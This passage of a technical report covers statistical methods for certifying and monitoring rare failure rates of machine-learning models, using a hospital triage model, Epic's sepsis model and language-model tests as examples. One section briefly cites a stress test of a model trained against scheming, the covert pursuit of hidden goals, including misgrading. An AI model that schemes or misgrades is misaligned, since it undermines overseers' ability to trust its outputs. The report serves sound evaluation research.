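or about 160 times the required rate. Reducing the margin to 1 in 10,000 would take about 750 million cases of each kind. The method can't detect the new infection either. If the records look the same as before, the second classifier can't agree with the model on the old ones and disagree on the new ones, so the discrepancy stays near zero while the failure rate quadruples.

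Chen and Xia's bound does allow for both kinds of shift. It pairs tested cases with similar cases from use, and states that

error in use ≤ tested error + a × covariate shift + b × concept shift.

The covariate shift is essentially the average distance between paired inputs, and the concept shift is the average difference between their right answers. The constant a depends on how fast the model's output and the measure of error can change, and the constant b depends on how sensitive the measure of error is to the right answer. Chen and Xia trained a model on one family of enzymes to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes change state, then calculated the bound for 179 other families. The errors were generally just below the bound.

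Measuring the concept shift for this bound requires correct answers for cases in use. A hospital that had those answers for a random sample of cases could count the failures directly. The bound also requires the model's output to change gradually with its input, but a yes-or-no flag changes abruptly at the cutoff. The bound is more useful for finding out why a model got worse than for certifying a low failure rate.

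### Estimating the operational profile

Dong and colleagues instead estimate the operational profile itself. They extend the method of Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, which weights the error rate in each small cell of the input space by the probability that an input lands there. Dong and colleagues make the cells smaller than the shortest distance between two known examples with different right answers, so that each cell should have only one right answer. If a cell still contains examples with different right answers, they count every input in it as a failure. They test the classifier on random inputs from each of the other cells and record how often it errs. They estimate the probability that an input lands in each cell by smoothing the pattern of inputs collected so far.

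If the mix of inputs changes, engineers can update only the probability that an input falls in each cell of the input space, which requires no labels. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the estimate while the system is running. In their main two-dimensional example, the average error rate over all cells is 0.30%, but weighting each cell by its probability raises it to 0.49%, because errors cluster where inputs are common.

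The classifier's error rate on ordinary test cases was 1.8%, almost four times the method's upper bound of 0.49%. If the test cases represent the profile, as the method assumes, the bound looks too low. Dong and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the classifier is robust to small changes in its inputs. The gap may also arise because the method misses consistent errors in empty cells, as noted earlier. It was wider in an example with sparse data (an error rate of 8% against a bound of 0.83%) and narrower in one with dense data (0.79% against 0.53%), as we would expect if empty cells were the cause.

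The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. Dividing each of twenty features into ten intervals would give 10^20 cells. For images, Dong and colleagues use a neural network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the profile from those, and test only a random selection of small regions. This version ignores the uncertainty in the estimated profile and in each region's error rate. They acknowledge that it is hard to justify treating the estimates for different cells as independent.

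### Monitoring after release

An estimate of the profile goes out of date, so the hospital also needs to watch for failures after release. Suppose it assesses 200 patients a day and the model's failure rate jumps from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. Assume for now that staff learn of every failure immediately.

Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced control charts in 1924. A Shewhart chart compares each period's count with a fixed limit, usually three standard deviations above the average. With 6,000 patients a month, the triage model should average 0.6 failures, and the limit is 2.9, so three failures in a month trigger an alarm. The chart tests each month separately, so a long run of slightly bad months might never trigger one.

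A cumulative-sum chart, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, accumulates evidence over time. To detect a rise from 1 to 5 failures in 10,000 patients, the hospital keeps a score that goes up by 1 with each failure and falls steadily by 1 for every 4,000 patients, but never below zero. The hospital raises an alarm when the score reaches 3. Four failures within 20 days would trigger it, and so would a larger number over a longer period. The chart amounts to running Wald's sequential test and restarting it whenever the evidence favours the lower rate.

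| | Shewhart chart | Cumulative sum, alarm at 3 | Cumulative sum, alarm at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to a false alarm | 3.6 years | 12 years | 2.5 years |
| Average delay after a rise to 5 in 10,000 | 52 days | 55 days | 37 days |
| Average delay after a rise to 2 in 10,000 | 249 days | 414 days | 181 days |

With the alarm at 3, the cumulative-sum chart detects the larger rise almost as fast as the Shewhart chart and gives less than a third as many false alarms. Detection takes 55 days, during which the model fails on five or six patients. A doubled failure rate goes unnoticed for over a year. These delays assume that every failure is discovered. If half were never discovered, the same chart would take 224 days instead of 55 to detect the larger rise.

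### Bounds that stay valid at any time

Charts give an alarm but don't estimate the failure rate. The hospital could recalculate an ordinary 95% confidence bound every day, but each bound has a chance of being wrong. If the hospital kept checking indefinitely, it would almost certainly get a wrong one eventually.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after each case, and the probability that every interval contains the true rate is at least 95%. To construct one, the hospital can choose weights for the possible failure rates in advance. After each patient, it uses these weights to average the probability of the results so far over the possible rates, then divides that average by the probability of the same results under each candidate rate. For the true rate, this ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The hospital can therefore discard every candidate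 whose ratio reaches 20, and the remaining rates form the interval.

With exponentially declining weights that average 1 in 100,000, the upper bound after n patients without a failure is about

ln(20 × (1 + n/100,000)) / n.

After 30,000 patients, the confidence sequence gives an upper bound of 1.09 in 10,000, compared with 1.00 for the ordinary bound. The model would meet the required rate after about 32,800 patients without a failure instead of 29,956, a modest increase that allows daily checks. Poorly chosen weights make the sequence wider, though it remains valid. With equal weights for all rates from 0 to 1, the bound after 30,000 patients is 4.4 in 10,000.

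*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) builds on this kind of continuous checking and argues that a monitor should ignore harmless shifts and warn only when a measure such as the error rate has become significantly worse. The monitor needs some true labels, but they can arrive late or in batches.

Averaging the failure rate over the period since release can delay a warning. Suppose the model has assessed 73,000 patients in a year at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and the rate then rises to 5 in 10,000. The average since release takes another four months to pass 2 in 10,000, even if the hospital knows both rates exactly. A cumulative-sum chart avoids this because its score returns to zero during periods with few failures.

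### Detecting harmful shifts with few labels

Hospitals often can't get labels quickly. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that labels may be delayed, costly or unavailable, and recommends separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for worse performance. If doctors rechecked ten random triage patients a day, they would find a failure only once every 200 days on average, even if the system failed on 5 patients in 10,000.

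*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements a few true labels with machine-generated ones, using the prediction-powered inference described earlier. It calculates a lower bound, valid at any time, on the average error since release, and warns when this bound exceeds the normal level by a set margin. Machine-generated labels help most when they are accurate, and for triage they would have to identify the patients that the model misses.

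Other methods need no labels from the cases in use. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a monitor that samples plausible alternative versions of a model and tracks how much they disagree on new data. More disagreement suggests that the data have shifted toward cases whose answers can't be determined from the training examples. The paper reports tests on heart disease records, hospital data and images. Like the disagreement discrepancy, this measure can't detect a concept shift that leaves the records unchanged.

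A shift in the records can also come from a fault in the data, such as a software update that starts recording temperatures in Fahrenheit. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that such a fault and a change in the population can produce the same observed shift but affect the model differently. They reproduce each change on older cases with known labels, then estimate how the model performs and how much it would gain if engineers repaired the fault. In experiments with real datasets and simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates. With this method, the hospital could learn that a sudden rise in apparent fevers calls for repairing the software, not retraining the triage model. But the method can only reproduce changes that appear in the records, so the hospital would still have to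 follow up patients to discover the new infection.

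## Can a low average failure rate hide a high one in part of the data?

The overall failure rate is a weighted mean of the rates in the groups that make up the population:

failure rate = Σ w_g × r_g, summed over all groups g,

where w_g is the share of cases in group g and r_g is that group's failure rate. No single term can exceed the total, so r_g is at most the overall rate divided by w_g. A group that makes up 1% of patients could therefore have a failure rate of 1 in 100 while the triage model as a whole fails on only 1 in 10,000. Engineers know such differences from hardware, which can fail more often at some temperatures than at others. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, conjecture that the same approach could work for learned classifiers.

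Testing on a random sample does little to rule out a high failure rate in a small group. Of 30,000 test cases, about 300 would come from a group that makes up 1% of patients. If the model passes all 300, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% for the group, a hundred times the required rate of 1 in 10,000. Dividing the overall bound of 1 in 10,000 by the group's share gives the same figure. Showing that the group meets the required rate would take 30,000 tests from that group without a failure, and a random sample would need 3 million patients to include that many.

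The National Academies report calls for benchmark data sets that split a task into scenarios. The aim is to keep risk below a set tolerance for a range of mixes of those scenarios. If the range includes every possible mix, the model has to meet the tolerance in each scenario, because a mix can consist of a single scenario.

### Bounds for many groups at once

A hospital that sorts patients by five age bands, two sexes and ten main complaints has 100 groups. If it calculates a 95% bound for each group, as many as five of the bounds could be wrong on average. To be 95% confident that all 100 hold at once, it can calculate each at 99.95% confidence (the Bonferroni correction). With G groups and no failures in n tests of a group, that group's bound rises from 3/n to about ln(20 × G)/n. The table assumes 30,000 tests without a failure, divided equally among the groups.

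| Groups | Tests in each | Separate bounds, per 10,000 | Bounds that hold together, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 10 | 18 |
| 100 | 300 | 99 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 950 | 2,800 |

With 100 equal groups, dividing up the data raises the bounds by a factor of 100, and the correction raises them by a further factor of 2.5. If the test finds no failures, the hospital can avoid the correction. The overall bound of 1 in 10,000 holds with 95% confidence, and whenever it holds, dividing it by each group's share of the data gives bounds that are valid for all groups at once. This gives a bound of 1% for each group, compared with 2.5% with the correction. The advantage disappears if there are several failures. After six, the overall bound is 3.95 in 10,000, so this method gives 3.95% for every group, while the corrected bound for a group with no failures is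 still 2.5%.

The correction is essential for showing that a group fails too often. Every failure falls in some group, so a tester who waited to see where a failure occurred could always pick a group that seemed unacceptable. One failure among 300 patients gives a lower bound of 1.7 in 10,000, which is above the required rate, but correcting for 100 groups reduces the bound to 0.017 in 10,000.

### The worst part of the population

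A model may perform badly on a group of patients that testers did not think to check. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied substantially across combinations of age and race, but checking age and race separately did not reveal this.

Li and colleagues consider every subpopulation of at least a chosen size, so the tester doesn't have to name specific ones in advance. The tester chooses a set of attributes, such as a patient's age and main complaint, and a minimum share α of the population. Let μ(z) be the failure rate among patients with attributes z. The worst-subpopulation failure rate, W(α), is the average of μ over the fraction α of patients for whom μ is highest. Investors use the same calculation, called conditional value at risk, to measure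 large losses.

At the city hospital described earlier, a tenth of patients are over 80. The model fails on 5 in 10,000 of them and on 0.5 in 10,000 of the other patients. If age is the only attribute, W(10%) is 5 in 10,000. W(20%) is 2.75 in 10,000, because half of the worst fifth are under 80. Li and colleagues also define a certificate of robustness, the smallest share at which W(α) is acceptable. Here that share is 90%, so the hospital can be sure of meeting the required rate only for subpopulations that include at least nine-tenths of its patients.

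The result depends on the chosen attributes. If they described each case completely, including the patient's true condition, μ would be either 0 or 1 and W(α) would be the overall failure rate divided by α, as in the first calculation of this section. Using fewer attributes gives a lower figure, but that figure covers only groups that those attributes can describe.

Testers can't observe μ directly, because each patient provides a single pass or failure and not a rate. Li and colleagues estimate it as follows:

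1. Use part of the test data to train a second model that predicts errors from the attributes.
2. On the remaining data, find the fraction α of cases with the highest predictions and average those predictions.
3. Correct this average by adding the mean difference between the actual and predicted errors in those cases.
4. Repeat with the parts of the data swapped, and average the results.

In data on 4,788 warfarin patients, four dosing models had a squared error in the worst 5% of patients that was up to six times the overall average. Four classifiers of satellite images were all about 60% accurate on images from 2003 to 2013, but one had a much lower estimated error on its worst subpopulation than the others. That classifier was the most accurate on images from 2016 to 2018, at 56% overall and 38% in Africa, compared with 51–53% and 31–33% for the others. A tester who chose by average error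 on the older images would have picked a different classifier, whose accuracy on the newer images fell to 51% overall and 31% in Africa.

Errors are common in these examples, but if the triage model passes all its tests, the second model has no failures to learn from, and the estimate is zero for every α. The method's guarantee for finite samples doesn't help either, because it includes an error term proportional to 1/(α√n), which is 0.58 for n = 30,000 and α = 1%. Li and colleagues don't specify the constant that multiplies this term, but it would have to be below about 1 in 6,000 for the guarantee to certify a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The method is better suited to comparing models and finding where they are weak. It also leaves the failure rate unknown in groups whose share of the data is smaller than α, and in groups that differ in something the records omit.

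### A fourth hospital

Hospitals are exchangeable if nothing known in advance sets one apart from the others. A fourth hospital then has a 1 in 4 chance of being worse than all three tested hospitals, by the same reasoning as for the distances between hospitals in the previous section. This chance is the same whether each tested hospital supplied 10,000 patients or 10 million.

Ordinary statistical methods treat patients as exchangeable. That assumption fails here because a case from a new source is not exchangeable with pooled data that include several cases from the same source, as *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) explains. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) develops methods that require only hierarchical exchangeability, which means that hospitals are exchangeable with each other and patients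 are exchangeable within each hospital.

*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for error margins. The method gives each of K tested hospitals a weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among its patients' errors. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite error, which stands for the unseen hospital. For the waiting-time model, three hospitals would leave a quarter of the weight on the infinite error, so no finite margin could have guaranteed coverage above 75%. Guaranteeing 99.99% coverage with a finite margin would take at least 9,999 hospitals.

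That guarantee combines the risk of drawing a bad hospital with the risk of drawing an unusual patient. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. For each tested hospital, the method finds the margin that covers the required share of patients, then ranks these margins. With 19 hospitals, the largest margin covers that share of patients at the next hospital with 95% probability. With 39, the second largest gives the same probability. The method doesn't require patients at the same hospital to be independent of each other.

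The same reasoning applies to the triage model's failure rate. If the model passes 10,000 independent tests at each of three hospitals, the upper bound on its failure rate at each is 3 in 10,000. We can then be at least 70% confident that the rate at a fourth hospital is at most 3 in 10,000. The remaining 30% allows 25% for the chance that the fourth hospital has the highest rate and 5% for sampling error. This confidence applies to a hospital drawn at random. Duchi and colleagues show that no method can guarantee exact coverage for each particular hospital without further assumptions.

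Mallick and colleagues add a way to use a few cases from the new site. Their method uses some of them to adjust the predictions to that site and the others to replace part of the infinite error with observed errors. It works best with many reference groups, because it has to set one aside. With three hospitals of 10,000 patients each, 1,000 local cases would still leave about 32% of the weight on an infinite error, which is more than without this addition.

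### Many patients from few hospitals

Patients at the same hospital share its equipment, its record-keeping and its local illnesses, so their test results tend to be alike. Let ρ be the correlation between the results for two patients at the same hospital. If each hospital supplies m patients, this clustering multiplies the variance of the average failure rate by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Dividing the number of tests by this factor, called the design effect, gives the effective sample size. With 10,000 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.001, the factor is 11, so 30,000 cases are roughly as informative as 2,700 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures therefore rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. The table shows other ways of collecting the cases, assuming the same correlation.

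| Hospitals | Patients from each | Effective sample size | Upper bound, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 | 2,700 | 11 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 3,000 | 10 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 100 | 27,300 | 1.1 |

Ten times as many patients from the same three hospitals would barely lower the bound, but drawing the original 30,000 from 300 hospitals would almost remove the problem.

If the average failure rate is 1 in 10,000, even a correlation of 0.001 implies that the rates at individual hospitals have a standard deviation of about 3 in 10,000, three times the average. Data from three hospitals with few or no failures aren't enough to determine whether the true correlation is higher or lower than 0.001.

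The figure of 1 in 900 is also approximate. The design effect gives the correct variance, but the chance of a clean test depends on the whole distribution of hospital rates. If the rates follow a beta distribution with this correlation, the bound is about 1 in 2,400. If some hospitals have a rate of zero and the rest share one higher rate, the bound is about 1 in 580.

All these figures describe the average over a wider population of hospitals, from which the three are a random sample. If a claim covers only the three tested hospitals, the variation between them doesn't matter, and the bound of 1 in 10,000 holds for their equally weighted average.

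### Evidence from real hospitals

A well-documented case is a model from Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scored a patient with sepsis above one without, was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It therefore missed sepsis in 4.4% of all hospitalisations, but in 67% of those where the patient had sepsis.

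The developer had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which supported the study, notes in *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* that the developer's definition relied on the treatment patients received, whereas the Michigan researchers used diagnostic criteria.

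Other hospitals had different results. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a 2023 study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists each hospital's results. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, although the 95% interval for each hospital was no more than 0.03 wide. The hospital with the most encounters, nearly 234,000, had the lowest AUC. Having more patients made the estimate for each hospital more precise, but no more useful for predicting how well the model would do at another hospital.

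The developer reported a range of figures from three sites, and Michigan and all nine hospitals scored below it. If the three sites all scored within that range, they were the top three of the 13 hospitals. That would happen only 1 time in 286 if the hospitals were exchangeable, so exchangeability is doubtful here. The nine hospitals also belong to one network, so they may resemble each other more than hospitals in general do.

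An average can match the developer's claim and still hide this variation. For another Epic model, which predicts when patients will deteriorate, Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUC of 0.79, close to the developer's 0.80. At seven hospitals in one health system, though, the AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. For each of the five models whose results they pooled, at least 93% of the variation between sites was beyond what chance would explain. That percentage is high partly because the samples were very large, which makes even small differences stand out from chance.

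Epic has since released a second version of the sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. The last row of the table is calculated from its figures.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
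|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score cutoff that catches 60% of the sepsis cases analysed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share caught if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but its performance still varied between sites by more than sampling error could explain. A hospital that copied another's cutoff could miss many more cases than it expected. The researchers left out patients who had no blood count and developed sepsis in their first hour, because the developer advises against using the model's scores for them. A hospital that requires the model to catch sepsis in every patient would have to count these cases as failures.

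The researchers also compared groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance followed each group's sepsis rate, with no major deviations. But they examined each characteristic separately, which could miss differences like those in the warfarin example.

These studies are strong evidence that a clinical model can perform very differently from one hospital to the next, even after local adjustment. They don't show how much a failure rate near 1 in 10,000 would vary. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, and misses in these studies were thousands of times more common than the triage model's required rate.

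### What better sampling can fix

Testers can choose how many cases to take from each group of patients instead of using the mix in which patients arrive. Suppose they take 15,000 of the 30,000 test cases from the group that makes up 1% of patients and 15,000 from everyone else, and the model passes them all. The small group's bound falls from 100 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, but the overall bound doubles, also to 2 in 10,000, because fewer tests cover the other 99% of patients. If the model passed 30,000 tests from each group with no failures, the hospital could certify both groups at the required rate.

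Finding the patients may be harder than testing them. An emergency department that sees 200 patients a day sees only two from such a group, so collecting 30,000 would take 41 years. A hundred similar hospitals could collect them in five months, which would also reduce the effect of clustering.

Targeted sampling works only for groups that testers can identify. According to the National Academies report, finding the dimensions along which a data set varies too little is an open problem. For example, if hospitals don't record whether patients speak the local language, testers can't deliberately include more patients who don't speak it.

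A new hospital can avoid relying on exchangeability by testing the model on its own patients before using it. It could record the model's outputs without showing them to staff, as the four health systems did with the old sepsis model after they switched to the new one. At 200 patients a day, collecting 30,000 cases would take 150 days, and doctors would still have to determine which patients had needed urgent care.

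## How can failures too rare for ordinary testing be measured?

Developers of language models often report that a test found no failures. In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained against scheming, the covert pursuit of hidden goals. They found no cases of misgrading, one kind of misconduct, in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 930 at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model used a million times a day would fail over 1,000 times a day.

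A test with no failures also can't show whether a change to the model helped. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, extra training (fine-tuning) to write more secure code. The original and fine-tuned models typically both had no failures in 2,000 runs each. It took about 350,000 runs to confirm that the training had made failures rarer.

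### Testing likely failures more often

Importance sampling tests failure-prone cases more often than they occur, then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of case x under the operational profile and q(x) the probability with which testers draw it. After n tests on cases x₁ to xₙ,

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over all the tests,

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure on a case that testers draw ten times too often therefore counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as q(x) is above zero for every case that can occur and fail.

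Suppose the triage model fails on 1% of the patients in a group that makes up 1% of the population, and never on anyone else. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Testers run 2,000 cases and draw half of them from this group, so p/q for the group is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. They should see about ten failures, which gives an estimate of 10 × 0.02/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, they would need about 100,000 cases to see ten failures.

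Suppose the model also has a fault that the testers don't know about, which affects 1 in 10,000 of the other patients. The true failure rate is then about 2 in 10,000. The 1,000 tests on other patients have a 90% chance of missing this fault, in which case the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000. If the fault appears once, that failure is weighted as 1.98 failures and raises the estimate to about 11 in 10,000. The estimate would be correct on average if the whole set of tests were repeated many times, but almost every set would give an estimate that is too low or far too high.

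Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of tests needed to measure a known kind of failure, but not the number needed to rule out an unknown one. The 1,000 failure-free tests on other patients show only that the failure rate for those patients is at most 30 in 10,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) says "under-coverage" occurs when q seldom draws failures that matter, and warns that the resulting weights can become large enough to ruin the estimate.

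The best possible q would draw only failing cases, each in proportion to how often it occurs. Every test would then give exactly the true failure rate, but testers would have to know that rate to construct q. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein published in 1999, approaches this ideal in steps:

1. Draw cases from the current q, which starts out equal to p.
2. Keep the cases on which the model failed, and weight each by p(x)/q(x).
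3. Move q towards the features that these weighted failures share.
4. Repeat several times, then mix some of the original p back in.

The last step limits the damage from a poor q. If a tenth of the final mixture is p, no failure can have a weight above ten. The method also needs some failures to start from, because without them it can't update q.

### Failures that cluster

Importance sampling saves the most tests when failures cluster in a small part of the input space. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found such clusters when they tested three language models on arithmetic. They made about 100,000 versions of each school word problem by varying the names and numbers. The models answered each version several times, and a version counted as a failure if a model's most common answer was wrong.

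For each model, there was a problem on which one parameter value accounted for most of the failures. On a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct occurred when the ratio contained exactly one cup of water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. On another problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a fraction was 2/7. On a third, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite occurred when an area was 35, and the model often multiplied 35 by 43 incorrectly.

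Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find these clusters, then compared importance sampling with ordinary sampling. The table shows the factor by which importance sampling reduced the number of model runs needed for a confidence interval of the same width.

| Model and problem | Majority of 4 answers | Majority of 8 | Majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, problem 6 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 156 |
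| Qwen, problem 0 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 16 |
| Qwen, problem 4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini, problem 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The saving of 156 times is exceptional, as the median was about 4.6 times across the 17 combinations of model and problem with the most answers per version. Taking a majority often helps because it removes random slips and leaves the mistakes that a model makes consistently. Kim and colleagues expect smaller savings when a model answers only once, which is how most people use these models.

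The published savings are also somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues chose the best settings for each case after the fact, considering only settings whose 99% intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. They could check this because they had stored answers to every version of every problem. A tester who doesn't know the true rate would have to choose the settings in advance and trust the interval.

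Even so, the measurements revealed differences that an ordinary benchmark would miss. On one problem, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but their failure rates were 2.5, 3.3 and 6.1 in 10,000. The worst model failed 2.4 times as often as the best. In a test of 1,000 versions of the problem, each model would be expected to fail less than once.

These problems suit importance sampling because testers know the probability of every version and can generate as many as they like. A hospital can't generate real patients, and it has no formula for how often each kind of record occurs. It can oversample groups whose share of patients it knows, as in the example above, but the clusters may not match those groups.

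### Sampling a model's outputs

A language model can also respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, so the failure rate for a prompt is the probability that a random response fails. Testers can calculate the probability of any given response by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens (words or parts of words). They can therefore draw responses from an altered model that fails more often and correct exactly for the alteration. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates from 1,000 such samples agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones on most prompts in a benchmark of harmful requests.

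Multilevel splitting estimates the rate of a rare failure in stages. Testers define a score that rises as a case gets closer to failing, divide it into levels, and estimate the chance of reaching each level from the one below. If failure is the sixth level and the chance at each level is 1 in 10, the failure rate is 1 in a million. With 1,000 samples per level, testers need about 6,000 samples instead of millions, provided that the score tracks progress towards failure.

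*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to the internal activations of models with one to four layers to estimate how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. The rates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the token, and so gave an estimate of zero. Splitting reduced this problem, but it relied on a fitted approximation of how the activations are distributed.

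The best estimator depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Splitting did better in most of Parulekar and Liu's comparisons that penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, a method that tends to overestimate could do better. For a hospital deciding whether a model is safe enough, an estimate three times too low is worse than one three times too high.

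Splitting and importance sampling both need some guide to where failures lie. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal representations as that guide. The method samples only from the original model, which avoids training a second one, and regularly reallocates samples to the partial responses that look most likely to end in failure. The paper reports better efficiency and reliability than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks.

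### Extrapolating from a model that fails often

ALE, the method of Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, measures the failure rate where failures are common and extrapolates to where they are rare. It applies to a model that developers have fine-tuned to fail less. Fine-tuning changes the probability of each next token, and ALE reverses and exaggerates that change. At step α, a token's probability is proportional to

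p_original × (p_original / p_tuned)^α.

Step −1 gives the fine-tuned model, step 0 gives the original, and larger positive steps give models that behave less and less like the fine-tuned one. In the main example, the model has to write a comparison of two secret codes that doesn't leak information through how long it takes. It fails if it writes a plain equality test. At step 4.5, it failed in 124 of 1,024 runs, or 12%.

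Those 124 failures also show how fast the failure rate changes with α. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing responses, so the slope of its logarithm equals the average slope of the log-probabilities of the failures sampled, apart from sampling error. ALE then draws a straight line:

ln(rate at the target) = ln(rate measured) − slope × number of steps between them.

Suppose the slope implies that failures become five times rarer with each step. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away from step 4.5, so its failure rate would be 12% divided by 5^5.5, or about 1.7 in 100,000. If the true factor were six, the rate would be about 0.6 in 100,000, so a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimated failure rate.

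The essential assumption is that the log failure rate stays on a straight line all the way to the target. No theorem guarantees this, and the line must bend eventually because a failure rate can't exceed 100%. ALE is meant to measure just before the bend, which it locates by checking how far a few thousand unlabelled responses depart from the original model's behaviour.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. With about 1,000 labelled runs per measurement, 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. Among the 12 rates for longer pieces of code, one estimate was an eighth of the direct count and another was five times the direct count. All the tests used fine-tuned versions of one small model on short coding tasks, and they covered only rates for which direct counting had found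 at least five failures. The method's accuracy is therefore still untested for rates too low to count directly, where it would be most useful.

The same runs also give an importance-sampling estimate, which doesn't assume a straight line. For short expressions, where failures take only one form, both estimates were typically within a factor of about 1.4 of the direct count. For longer code, importance sampling was sometimes far off. In one task, the altered model's failures included none of the failing programs found by direct counting. The importance-sampling estimate was too low by a factor of about 77, and its 95% interval was 0.8% to 2% of the directly counted rate. ALE's straight-line estimate was too high by a factor of 1.3.

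In another experiment, one failing response supplied 99% of an importance-sampling estimate. When Reichherzer and colleagues altered the model slightly more, that response didn't appear among the 1,024 runs, and the estimate fell to 1/283 of the direct count. The altered model failed often in both cases, so testers who see many failures may get little warning that they have missed the ones that would contribute most to the estimate.

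### Extrapolating from the worst prompts seen

In ordinary use, each person writes a different prompt, and a few prompts may be far more dangerous than the rest. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of prompts to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. For each prompt in the small set, it finds the elicitation probability, the chance that a random response shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is informative even if no test response showed the behaviour, because a prompt with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is more worrying than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

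Extreme value theory describes how the largest value in a sample grows as the sample gets bigger. Under fairly general conditions, the extreme values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which they apply to a score:

score = −ln(−ln(elicitation probability)).

With this pattern, the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The line is fitted to the ten highest scores and extended to larger numbers of prompts.

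For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the straight line means it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

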